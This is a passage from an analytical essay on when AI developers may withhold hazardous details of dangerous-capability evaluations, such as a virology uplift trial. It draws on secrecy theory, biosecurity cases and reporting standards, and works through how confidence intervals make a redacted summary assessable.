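People can't ask for the reasons behind a secret unless they know it exists. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) distinguishes government secrets that people know exist from those they don't, using the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's terms "shallow" and "deep". If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what was said, the content of the meeting is a shallow secret. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, its content is a deep secret. Gutmann and Thompson point out that people who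 face a shallow secret "at least have the opportunity to challenge the keepers".

Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. The virology trial is fairly shallow by these measures, since everyone knows it took place and roughly what it found. But if the developer had run four trials and mentioned only one, the other three would be deep secrets, and no reader of the phrase "significant uplift" would think to ask for them. A public rule about withholding evidence should therefore require the developer to log every dangerous-capability evaluation it runs, including those it does not cite.

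*What is deep secrecy* (2010), published by the National Security Archive, summarises Pozen's remedy as general rather than specific disclosure of secret activities, with oversight between branches and agencies of government where possible. The Archive, which works to bring government records to light, found his conclusion troubling because he accepts a great deal of middle ground between full exposure and full concealment. Its worry is reasonable, since a disclosure can be too general to be useful. Even a well-described shallow secret can hide wrongdoing. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon points to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or potentially illegal conduct by governments. Similarly, an AI developer could truthfully announce that it is withholding test transcripts without revealing that they show its testers stopping early because the results had begun to look bad.

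### Why necessity is not enough

Developers usually defend secrecy as necessary. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, distinguishes governments' claims that secrecy is necessary for the state to survive from their claims that it is necessary for a policy to work. Developers can similarly claim that publishing a test could contribute to an epidemic, or that it could spoil the test for later models, which might pick up the answers in training.

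Mokrosinska denies that necessity of either kind makes secrecy a legitimate exercise of democratic authority. Authority has to operate within limits that people can state in advance, and she argues that nobody can state such limits for necessity. If a rule lets officials withhold information above some threshold of danger, they can argue that meeting an unforeseen threat requires a lower threshold. She cites the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, who imagines a complete list of the emergencies that justify suspending the law. A government can always say that the latest emergency is urgent enough to justify suspending the list. Tushnet thinks such legal provisions give officials only a "fig leaf".

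Her example of the danger is the British government's refusal to release the Cabinet minutes of March 2003, when ministers discussed military action in Iraq. The government used a veto reserved for exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, objected that the most significant Cabinet discussions would always be the ones vetoed as exceptional. Safety evaluations are open to the same abuse, because a developer can most easily claim a hazard for the results that matter most to the public.

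Mokrosinska thinks necessity can still vindicate secrecy, meaning that people look back and, all things considered, do not regret it. She allows that this might be true of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons in secret even from many of its own workers, but she still counts its secrecy as undemocratic. A developer that prevents an attack by hiding a result may earn people's gratitude later, but it can't offer the virologist that future gratitude as a reason now.

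Mokrosinska also argues against Gutmann and Thompson that if no rule can capture necessity, public deliberation about what is necessary cannot authorise secrecy either. This seems too strong for model evaluations. She builds on work by Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon about torture, which they think officials should not even consider in ordinary circumstances. Access to test results is different, since hospitals and courts keep some records confidential under ordinary rules without destroying the general case for openness. The need to withhold hazardous test details is also foreseeable, not a sudden emergency. A developer that tests every new model for virology knows the file will contain a dangerous task, so it can say beforehand what it will withhold. Her argument is still a strong objection to any clause that lets a developer withhold "whatever is necessary".

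Mokrosinska bases her own defence of state secrecy on the content-independence of political authority, not on necessity. On this view, a directive binds people because of who issued it and by what procedure, whatever its merits. Citizens can therefore authorise policies without examining their content. If so, she argues, they can also authorise policies whose content the state conceals from them. She limits this to policies that respect the values for which people accept political authority, such as justice and equality, and that officials adopt by the proper procedure. She also limits it to shallow secrets, which citizens know exist. A restriction on access is meant to direct citizens not to seek certain information, and it cannot direct people who have never heard of it. Nor can citizens demand an account of a programme they do not know exists.

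This defence is of almost no use to a private developer, because no democratic procedure gave the developer its power. It could be more useful to a government institute acting under a statute, but even then it would give citizens only a reason to comply. A legislature can make a ban on virology binding on people who think the ban is a mistake, but it can't make a trial sound by voting for it. A reason to comply therefore doesn't help the virologist's neighbour, who is asking whether the model is safe.

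### The same problem one level up

Suppose the virologist accepts the developer's rule completely. She may still have no idea whether the developer followed it:

1. The developer may withhold a detail only if publishing it would be hazardous.
2. Whether publishing a detail would be hazardous depends on what the detail is.
3. The public cannot see what it is.
4. So the public cannot assess whether the developer may withhold it.

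Adding another rule does not solve this. If a rule lets the developer withhold whatever a committee finds hazardous, whether the committee had good grounds still depends on the same hidden details. Thompson concedes a similar point, that a judgement about a general policy often misses what is controversial in a particular application.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar raises the problem for institutions. Legislative committees that oversee secret programmes have to meet in private, so citizens can ask "who guards the guardians?" about them too. Mokrosinska adds that such committees usually depend on the secret-keepers for information.

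Defenders of oversight reply by proposing better procedures, and Mokrosinska collects several of them. A committee can include the government's opponents. In Germany, for example, the majority and minority parties take turns chairing the committee that oversees the intelligence services. Sagar objects that opponents can have partisan aims, in which case a panel of independent experts could oversee instead. A second stage of review gives the overseers a reason to be careful, because other people may read their proceedings. The power to subpoena documents makes a committee less dependent on the goodwill of those it oversees.

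These measures make abuse less likely and give the public something to judge, such as who sat on the committee and whether it could compel the developer to produce the file. They don't show that a particular decision was correct. Disclosing a secret once it is no longer dangerous lets outsiders compare the committee's decision with the facts and decide how far to trust its next one, though this comes too late to prevent the harm from a bad decision. Later disclosure works better for computer security than for biology. Publishing a software vulnerability does little harm once people have patched it, but a method for making a virus may stay dangerous for decades, so a committee that deals with such methods could work for years without building a public record of correct decisions.

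The objection is also too broad, because premise 2 is false for details such as the number of participants, which is harmless whatever it is. If a rule specifies by category what the developer may withhold, for example prompts but not participant numbers, outsiders can check much of its application by reading what the developer published. The problem remains for judgements within a category, such as whether a particular prompt is dangerous, where the virologist has to rely on the people who saw the prompt.

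Even if the two-level answer succeeded, it would justify only the secrecy. The virologist might be convinced that the developer was right to hide the task and still have no reason to think the trial supports refusing her request. Similarly, a court may have an excellent reason to hear a witness in private, but that reason doesn't show that the testimony is true.

### A rule for withholding test results

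Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes a restriction committee and procedure in enough detail to use. The proposal is for research claims, including those that people use to justify deploying a model. With some changes, it gives a developer the following rule:

1. The developer may withhold a detail as hazardous only if publishing it would materially help someone cause serious harm. Embarrassment and doubts about the result are not grounds. If the developer withholds something as a trade secret, it must say so separately.
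2. The burden of proof is on whoever wants secrecy. That person must state in writing who could misuse the detail and how, how likely and how severe the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access would reduce it, how much the developer will disclose, and when the committee will look at the question again. If any of these five parts is missing, the committee does not approve the restriction.
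3. A committee decides, and its members sign the decision by name.
4. The developer publishes a log entry that gives the categories of material withheld and the general reason.
5. Every restriction has a re-evaluation date, or a condition that triggers a new review.
6. Anyone may appeal because the restriction is too broad, the committee is not independent enough, or the re-evaluation date has passed.

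Navaie's minimum committee consists of the study's principal investigator, a safety reviewer unaffiliated with the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still requires a named external reviewer. The requirements are stricter for evidence that justifies a deployment decision, such as the virology trial's. It must go to a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical research on human subjects, and the chair must attest that the committee completed all five parts in good faith.

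Some of these provisions are too generous to the developer. The principal investigator is the person whom a weak trial would embarrass most, so it would be better if she presented the case for secrecy without voting on it. An appeal goes to a "fresh" committee, but Navaie requires only half of its members to be new, so the other half could be reviewing their own decision. A developer could easily require all of them to be new. Outsiders will also find some grounds of appeal easier to use than others. They can see from the log that a review is overdue or that a committee member works for the company, but to show that a restriction is too broad, they would need the full account of who might misuse the material, which they can't see.

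There is no evidence yet that such committees make good decisions. Navaie presents the whole framework as a proposal, not a validated intervention. The reported audit tested only whether people can score published papers consistently against the framework's standards. Two coders agreed on 83% of 24 scores.

### What the log would say about the virology trial

Navaie's public log lists the disclosure level, the basic reason, who may have access, the categories withheld, the re-evaluation date and the names of those who signed. For the invented trial, a developer could publish the entry below, which adds a few fields to help outsiders follow up.

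| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision supported | The model refuses detailed help with virology |
| Evidence | One internal trial of novices, with and without the model |
| Categories withheld | The task; the participants' prompts and the model's answers; the scoring key |
| Ground | Publication could help a person with little training complete a dangerous task |
| Disclosure level | Controlled access: vetted outside reviewers may read the full file under confidentiality terms |
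| Decided | 5 October 2026 |
| Re-evaluation | 5 April 2027, or earlier if the same information becomes widely available |
| Signed | The chair, the safety reviewer and the outside virologist, each by name, with the chair's attestation |
| File check | A hash commitment, a short code that will later show whether anyone has changed the file |
| Appeals | A contact address and the date by which a new committee will answer |

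The categories have to be fairly general, because an entry that named the virus or the technique could itself be a clue.

This entry gives the virologist much more to check than "significant uplift" does. The number of participants and their success rates are not among the withheld categories, so if the developer has not published them, it has broken its own rule, and she can say so without knowing anything secret. She can look up the outside virologist's qualifications and any ties to the company. If nobody has reviewed the restriction by April, she can appeal on that ground alone. But she cannot tell from the entry whether the task resembled a real attack or whether the testers ran the trial competently, because an honest entry for a badly run trial could look the same.

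Her neighbour needs a different entry because the trial did not test the block. If the developer logs every evaluation and the log lists no test of the block, the neighbour can conclude that the developer has not tested it.

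## Separating hazardous detail from what citizens need to know

A rule that lets a developer withhold hazardous categories of evidence depends on someone sorting the evidence well. If the developer withholds the whole virology trial as hazardous, the virologist learns nothing from it, even though much of it would be useless to an attacker.

### How evidence from a test can do harm

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of his types matter here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of methods to choose from, so a warning about one of them shortens the search.

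The virology trial could create all three. The model's answers may contain dangerous data, the task may suggest an approach, and the announcement that the model helps novices may attract people who would not have thought of using it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier case, in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own bioterror programme. So even announcing "significant uplift" carries some risk, but the developer has already taken it, and adding that 60 people took part hardly increases it.

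How hazardous a detail is also depends on who might use it. Lewis and colleagues argue that publishing an easily discovered fact makes little difference if the likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, because they probably know it or soon will. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, the same fact could get many of them past an obstacle. The virology trial is about novices, so the developer can't justify publishing a transcript by saying that any virologist already knows its contents. Careless people matter too, since someone who repeats a dangerous experiment out of curiosity can cause an accident.

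### What each layer gives away

An evaluation has at least eight parts: the claim, the threshold, the design, the participants, the aggregate result, the test items, the transcripts and the elicitation methods (the techniques testers use to draw out what a model can do).

The threshold is the result at which the developer said in advance that it would act, for instance a doubling of novices' success rate. Citizens need to know it because a developer that sets the threshold after seeing the result can make any result pass or fail. A wrongdoer might infer that a model just below the threshold is still somewhat useful, but wouldn't learn how to use it.

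Citizens learn most from a study's design, participants and aggregate result. These answer most of the questions that the phrase "significant uplift" left open for the virologist, without revealing how to make a virus. The main detail that could help an attacker is a result broken down by step. If nearly everyone without the model failed at one step and most people with it passed, an attacker would learn from the breakdown what to ask the model about. The developer could publish the overall rates and share the breakdown only with reviewers.

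Test items include the scoring key, and a good scoring key for a dangerous task can come close to a set of instructions. Transcripts are more hazardous because they contain the answers that worked and the questions that produced them. They are also what a competent critic would most like to read. The virologist could tell from them whether the novices learned something from the model that they couldn't have found elsewhere, or only saved time searching. No wording removes this conflict, but the developer can describe in general terms the kinds of help the model gave and the mistakes it made.

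Elicitation methods matter most to the virologist's neighbour, who wants to know whether the block works and therefore how hard anyone has tried to get round it. But publishing a working jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguard, might give people access to information on every topic that safeguard covers. The developer can publish how many testers it used, how long they worked, whether they could retrain the model and how often they succeeded, but withhold the wording that worked.

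The table sorts the virology trial in this way.

| Layer | In the virology trial | Help to a wrongdoer | Help to a citizen | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model makes novices better at a dangerous task | Slight: draws attention to the model | Little on its own | Publish |
| Threshold | The gain at which the developer had decided to block virology help | Almost none | High | Publish |
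| Design | Whether novices planned or did laboratory work; time allowed; what the comparison group could use | Low, if it does not identify the task | High | Publish in general terms |
| Participants | 30 novices in each group, with their level of training | None | High | Publish without names |
| Aggregate result | 12 of 30 succeeded with the model, 4 of 30 without | Almost none beyond the claim | High | Publish |
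| Test items | The task and the scoring key | High | High for specialists, low for most people | Withhold; say how the developer wrote and checked them |
| Transcripts | The novices' prompts and the model's answers | Very high | High for specialists, low for most people | Withhold; summarise the kinds of help and error |
| Elicitation methods | Coaching in how to prompt; whether safeguards were off; prompts that worked | High for the prompts, low for the rest | High for the amount of effort | Publish the effort; withhold the prompts |

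Official advice is similar. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) for the AAIMES Network, an international network of government bodies that test AI. The paper advises evaluators to consider withholding datasets with safety-critical contents, lessons from adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and test questions that could end up in later models' training data. How much they withhold should depend on the audience. The public should get enough to understand the results. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, may see more under suitable controls, and the developer of the tested model may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. When evaluators can't publish a dataset, the institute wants them to explain how they built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples.

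This advice is vaguest where a developer would most like to stretch it. Under it, evaluators should withhold from the public every feature of a misuse test that "could assist malicious actors", but it sets no threshold for how much assistance counts, and almost any fact could assist someone a little. The post also makes transparency the default, which should count against such a broad reading, but a developer needs a definite threshold.

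### Pieces of a puzzle, and patches

Someone who sorts details one at a time can miss a danger that arises only when a reader combines them. Lewis and colleagues compare hazardous information to pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous because disclosing it saves an attacker the most work.

Suppose the developer states in its report that the virology task involved an airborne virus. An employee mentions in a talk that the scoring key had nine steps, and the developer advertises for graders who have worked with a particular family of viruses. Each statement is harmless alone, but a well-informed reader might combine them to guess the task. The developer therefore has to check each new disclosure against everything it has already made public, including its reports on earlier models.

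This argument is easy to abuse, because almost any fact might reveal something more when combined with others. A developer that relies on it should be able to tell a reviewer which other facts the detail could be combined with and what someone could then work out. It would not be able to do this for the number of participants.

How hazardous a detail is also changes over time. A software flaw does little harm once users have installed a fix, so a developer can often set a date for publishing its evidence. But some users never install the fix, and the technique a model used to find one flaw may find others that nobody has fixed.

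Biological knowledge usually stays hazardous for longer than knowledge of a software flaw, which an update can fix. Before a vaccine or drug can protect people, scientists have to develop and test it, factories have to make it, and health workers have to deliver it. The hazard may grow in the meantime. Lewis and colleagues point out that information becomes more dangerous if the technique needed to exploit it is about to get much cheaper.

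Secrecy can also delay defenses against a threat. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus, raising fears that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Lewis and colleagues record that some people thought the paper should not have been published, while some experts thought it was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs. Both views could be right, since the paper may have helped both attackers and defenders.

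### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed their papers before publication. It could only advise because it had no legal power over the journals, as Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

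The board first recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit methods and other details that would let people repeat the experiments to do harm, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board was unanimous. *US biosecurity board speaks out on H5N1 concerns* (Dean, 2012) quotes its explanation that the potential harm was unusually large and exceeded the benefits of full publication.

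In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health authorities watch for dangerous strains in nature, and that withholding useful information could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters found the data in Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that health authorities could make full use of it any time soon.

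The board had new information when it reversed its recommendation, so the reversal doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. One author had clarified that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the windpipe or nose, according to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). The board also considered unpublished findings about the disease's spread and received a classified briefing from security officials, so an outsider could read its reasons for publishing but could not check all the evidence behind them.

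The journals' editors were willing to consider omitting data only if flu researchers and health authorities who needed the full details could get them. The US government was trying to set up a system of controlled access, but by March it had not found one that worked. A plan to redact useful information therefore has to include a way for the people who need that information to get it.

The board's later report lists four features that may justify restricting research on the virus: the research creates a strain that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are missing or inadequate, and people could misuse the information with little extra knowledge and easily obtained skills and equipment. The board did not require all four, and said its split vote showed how much such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". With some adaptation, the list still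 gives a developer a better threshold than "could assist". The scoring key for the virology trial might plausibly raise most of these concerns, but the sample size raises none of them.

### GPT-2 and a disputed claim of danger

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text fluently. It released only a much smaller version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. Critics called the danger speculative, complained that academic researchers couldn't study the full model, and suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two researchers at Brown University had already released their own replica.

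A few months without much visible misuse could mean that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, that misuse was hard to detect, or that the delay had given people time to prepare. The replica is better evidence against the restriction, since it showed that a small team could get round it within months.

Outsiders could at least debate OpenAI's case while the debate still mattered. OpenAI had published test scores and samples of the model's writing, and anyone could experiment with the smaller versions. It had not measured whether people with the model would produce more convincing disinformation than people without it, so critics could identify a specific gap in its case. A developer worried about virology can't publish sample answers, because a convincing sample would itself be hazardous, so it has to rely more on numerical results.

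### An uplift trial with its numbers

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published those numbers for a real trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks for tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading AI models without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

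Because the team published its counts, readers can see that its finding of "no significant difference" is less reassuring than many would have assumed from those words alone. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people in either group did, it calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also compatible with no benefit.

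The team reduced the hazard when it designed the trial. Participants worked with harmless stand-ins, and the materials for different tasks were deliberately unrelated, so the steps together did not make a dangerous product. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, each had a representative on that board. The team published its analysis plan and code, and described the chat transcripts in general terms. For example, the models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about which materials to use in another task. The team does not list the transcripts among its available data.

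A critic can object that success or failure at the trial's harmless tasks shows little about a real attack. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst risk from advanced models. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it can't show that current ones are safe. Still, it shows that researchers can publish the size, design and overall result of a trial on a sensitive subject without publishing instructions for an attack.

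### Other reasons for secrecy

Developers also withhold evidence for reasons other than hazard, such as protecting trade secrets. Bostrom counts the risk that a competitor will obtain a firm's intellectual property as an information hazard, but the harm in that case is to the firm, not the public. A developer may reasonably keep testing software secret because it was expensive to build, but it shouldn't tell citizens that it did so to prevent an epidemic.

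Evaluators also keep test questions secret so that later models won't train on them. The AAIMES Network post argues that evaluators have to withhold a large share of the questions, since a developer could use the published ones to generate similar training material. This secrecy serves the public even when the questions are harmless. But it is justified only for the questions and answers, not for the score or the number of questions, and only until evaluators retire the test.

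Embarrassment is a worse reason for secrecy, though not always a dishonest one. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that publishing detailed meeting transcripts discouraged dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. Testers might likewise be less willing to criticise a trial if they expected the public to read every word. That is a reason to keep internal discussions private, but not to hide the flaw the testers were discussing.

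In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to list four practices firms may use when they would prefer a risk to stay hidden. Firms may influence what research people do, control who sees it, shape how credible it seems, and avoid acknowledging the risk. Only controlling who sees the research is secrecy in the ordinary sense. A developer that never tests its virology block, for example, has no embarrassing result to withhold, so an outsider who looks only for redactions will miss the problem.

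Some critics suspect developers of exaggerating danger for publicity and to bring about regulation that large companies can afford to comply with but smaller rivals can't. In October 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that favoured it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempted smaller developers, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because many of them were its customers.

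A company can profit from a true warning, so its incentives don't show whether the warning is true. Normally a company would answer the charge by showing its evidence. The developer in the invented case can safely publish part of its evidence, the success rates of its two groups. Readers could then argue about whether the difference justifies the block, whatever the company hoped to gain from announcing it, though they would still have to trust that the figures were genuine.

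Over-withholding is easiest to recognise when the missing detail is plainly harmless. Hong and colleagues published their sample size and success rates, so a developer that calls the same facts about its own trial hazardous needs to explain the difference. Giving full figures for reassuring trials but only verbal descriptions of alarming ones is also suspicious. Hazard alone is unlikely to be the reason if a developer refuses to show the file even to vetted experts who already work securely with more dangerous material, or keeps a software flaw secret long after nearly everyone has installed the fix.

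Sometimes it becomes clear that too much was withheld only after outsiders get access. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment was available, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples of the bacteria, Lewis and colleagues report, their findings contradicted the original claims about how different the sequence was and whether existing antitoxins worked. The researchers seem to have been trying to act responsibly, but their caution made it harder for others to discover that the danger was smaller than first reported.

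## Writing a redacted summary that can still be assessed

Once the developer has decided which parts of the virology trial are too hazardous to publish, it still has to write an account of the rest. It could publish many harmless facts and leave out the ones a critic needs. To meet the accessibility requirement, the summary has to let a trained reader look for gross errors in the developer's reasoning. For that, it has to give her eight things:

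- The claim: whose performance improved, at what kind of task, and which decision the developer bases on it.
- The threshold: what it was, when the developer chose it, and what result would have led to a different decision.
- The design: what the participants did, how long they had, which safeguards were off, and who graded the work.
- The comparison group: who was in it and what they were allowed to use.
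- The result with its uncertainty: counts for each group as well as percentages, and an interval for the difference.
- The limits: how the test differs from the danger it stands for.
- What the developer removed, by category, and why, with hazards kept apart from trade secrets.
- Whether the removal affects the conclusion.

The last item is easy to overlook. The developer can remove the novices' prompts without weakening its comparison of the two groups. Removing the task is more serious. The trial supports the block only if the task resembles an obstacle a real attacker would face, and nobody can judge that without seeing the task. An honest developer would admit this in the summary and name anyone outside the company who has checked the resemblance.

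A summary can include all eight and still mislead if the developer ran other trials and didn't mention them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, therefore asks whether evaluators tested earlier versions of a model without reporting it, and how they deal with the risk of selective reporting. It also suggests publishing a hash of any preregistration that has to stay private, such as a threshold written down before the trial, so that a reviewer can later confirm that nobody altered it. But a developer could commit to five different thresholds and later reveal only the convenient one, so the hash is useful only if the developer also logs every commitment.

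### Reporting tiers and the STREAM standard

A developer doesn't have to design its summary from nothing. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a biological evaluation by who should see them:

- The public should get the research question, the general scientific field, the methods in outline, the participants' backgrounds, the models tested, safe examples of tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations.
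- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, may also see fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results and the techniques used to improve the model's performance.
- Only those responsible for the model's safety, such as its developer and sometimes a government agency, should see specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets. A vulnerability can move to a wider audience once someone has fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months.

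The Forum wants public reports of studies with human participants to state how the participants performed, and thinks this is unlikely to add to the risk. By that advice, the developer should publish the success rates of both groups in the virology trial. But the Forum also says that the detailed methods of uplift studies should stay private or within trusted networks, and it doesn't define where an outline ends and detail begins. A developer could decide that the resources allowed to the comparison group count as detail and withhold them, and the virologist would then be unable to tell what the model had been compared with.

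The Forum also allows the tier to depend on the result. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only high-level information such as the overall risk level. The developer in the invented case could cite this passage to defend the phrase "significant uplift", but only by treating the number of participants as potentially harmful information. Withholding more when results are worse also lets readers who know the policy guess the result from how much is missing, but gives them no means to examine it.

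Some experts cited by the Forum want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This is good advice, because such claims need more proof and usually involve fewer working instructions for attackers. The Forum presents the scheme as the preliminary thinking of its member firms, whose own reports it would govern.

McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard is more exacting. It has 28 criteria in six groups: which threat the test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what they compared it with, and how they interpreted the results. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only its stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can properly scrutinise an evaluation only if the report satisfies every criterion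 that applies.

The criteria are specific enough that a vague answer fails. When human experts grade the answers, the developer has to report their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from the model, and how often they agreed. In its interpretation of the results, the developer has to say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether any of them disagreed. In one of the standard's model answers, three of eight members of an invented safety team dissent, and the report gives each person's reasons. That passage would show a critic where to look first without helping an attacker.

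STREAM also shows how to redact a test question. Its sample item asks for a method of altering a pathogen, with the pathogen and the altered trait blanked out. The sample answer includes a description of what is missing, for example four protocol steps of about 600 words, and the report lists the question's difficulty as 54th percentile. A reader can see what kind of knowledge the test requires without acquiring any of it. If even this would reveal too much, an independent party can vouch for the omitted detail.

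STREAM has two limits that matter for the virology trial. It grades the reporting, not the evaluation, so a bad test can earn full marks if its report makes the flaws visible. Its first version also covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, with only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. For that guidance, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run such studies, and many strongly doubted that a task done on paper or a computer could stand in for a realistic threat. So a summary of the virology trial should state prominently whether the novices wrote a plan or worked in a laboratory.

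### Three summaries of one trial

The developer could describe its result in at least three ways. The shortest is close to what it has already published:

> An internal trial found that the model gives novices significant uplift on a dangerous virology task. We therefore block detailed help with virology.

A sceptic can fairly object to the policy on the grounds that a result about novices may not justify refusing experts, but the summary contains no evidence for her to dispute.

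A second version gives the success rates:

> In an internal trial, 40% of novices completed a dangerous virology task with the model, compared with 13% without it. We therefore block detailed help with virology.

Now she can see that the model tripled the success rate and argue about whether that is enough. She can also ask how dangerous the task really was, given that about one novice in eight managed it without the model. But she can't tell how much of the difference is luck. The percentages would be the same if 6 of 15 people succeeded with the model and 2 of 15 without it, or if 120 of 300 did with it and 40 of 300 without. In the smaller trial, an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 57 percentage points, so the model could have made no difference or even slightly hindered people. In the larger trial, it runs from 20 to 33 points, which leaves little doubt that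 the effect is substantial.

The third version removes the ambiguity:

> In an internal trial, 12 of 30 novices (40%) completed a dangerous virology task with the model, compared with 4 of 30 (13%) without it. The difference is 27 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 5 to 48 points. We therefore block detailed help with virology.

Anyone can check the interval from the counts. With success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the standard error of the difference is

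√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂] = √[0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.133 × 0.867/30] ≈ 0.109.

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 21 points on either side of 27. The formula is rough for groups this small, but a common alternative, Newcombe's method, gives a similar interval of 4 to 46 points.

A sceptic can use these figures to test how fragile the result is. If the graders had failed two of the 12 novices who passed with the model, the difference would fall to 20 points and the interval would run from about −1 to 41. The case for an effect depends on a couple of borderline decisions, so she has good reason to ask who made them and whether they knew which novices had used the model. The developer can answer both questions without revealing the scoring key.

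She can also ask what the threshold was and when the developer chose it. Suppose the developer had decided beforehand to act if the model doubled novices' success rate. The observed rate tripled, so the trial met that condition, although the interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 8.3 and the true increase could be less than a doubling. But one of STREAM's model answers treats uplift as a sign of elevated concern only if it is at least 30 percentage points, and the gain in this trial was 27. A developer that chose its threshold after the trial could have used the same results from 60 people to justify either blocking virology or leaving it open.

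Even the third version needs the remaining items. The developer could add something like this:

> We decided before the trial to block this help if the model at least doubled novices' success rate. Participants had no biology training beyond school. They wrote plans over two days and did no laboratory work. Both groups could search the internet, and the model's safeguards were off for the group that used it. Two virologists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. We have removed the task, the scoring key and the transcripts because they could help someone carry out an attack. Our conclusion depends on the task resembling a real obstacle, which readers cannot check from this summary.

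After reading this supplement, the virologist might point out that a written plan is a long way from a working virus, or that a result about people with school biology is weak evidence of how much the model adds to her own abilities. She might still accept the block as a precaution, but either way she would be responding to the developer's actual reasons.

### What developers have published

In practice, even detailed reports have omitted much of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. These reports were among the most detailed available at the time. Two analysts independently graded most of the evaluations, all three authors then settled disagreements together, and the companies'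 safety teams had a chance to object. The three graders had also helped to write STREAM, so they had some stake in it, but they published their reasons for each grade.

OpenAI's best-reported evaluation at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's. When Reed and colleagues combined the best reporting of each item from any of the three companies, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied, including eight that were fully satisfied. A developer can't easily call an item too dangerous to publish if a competitor has published the same item about a similar test.

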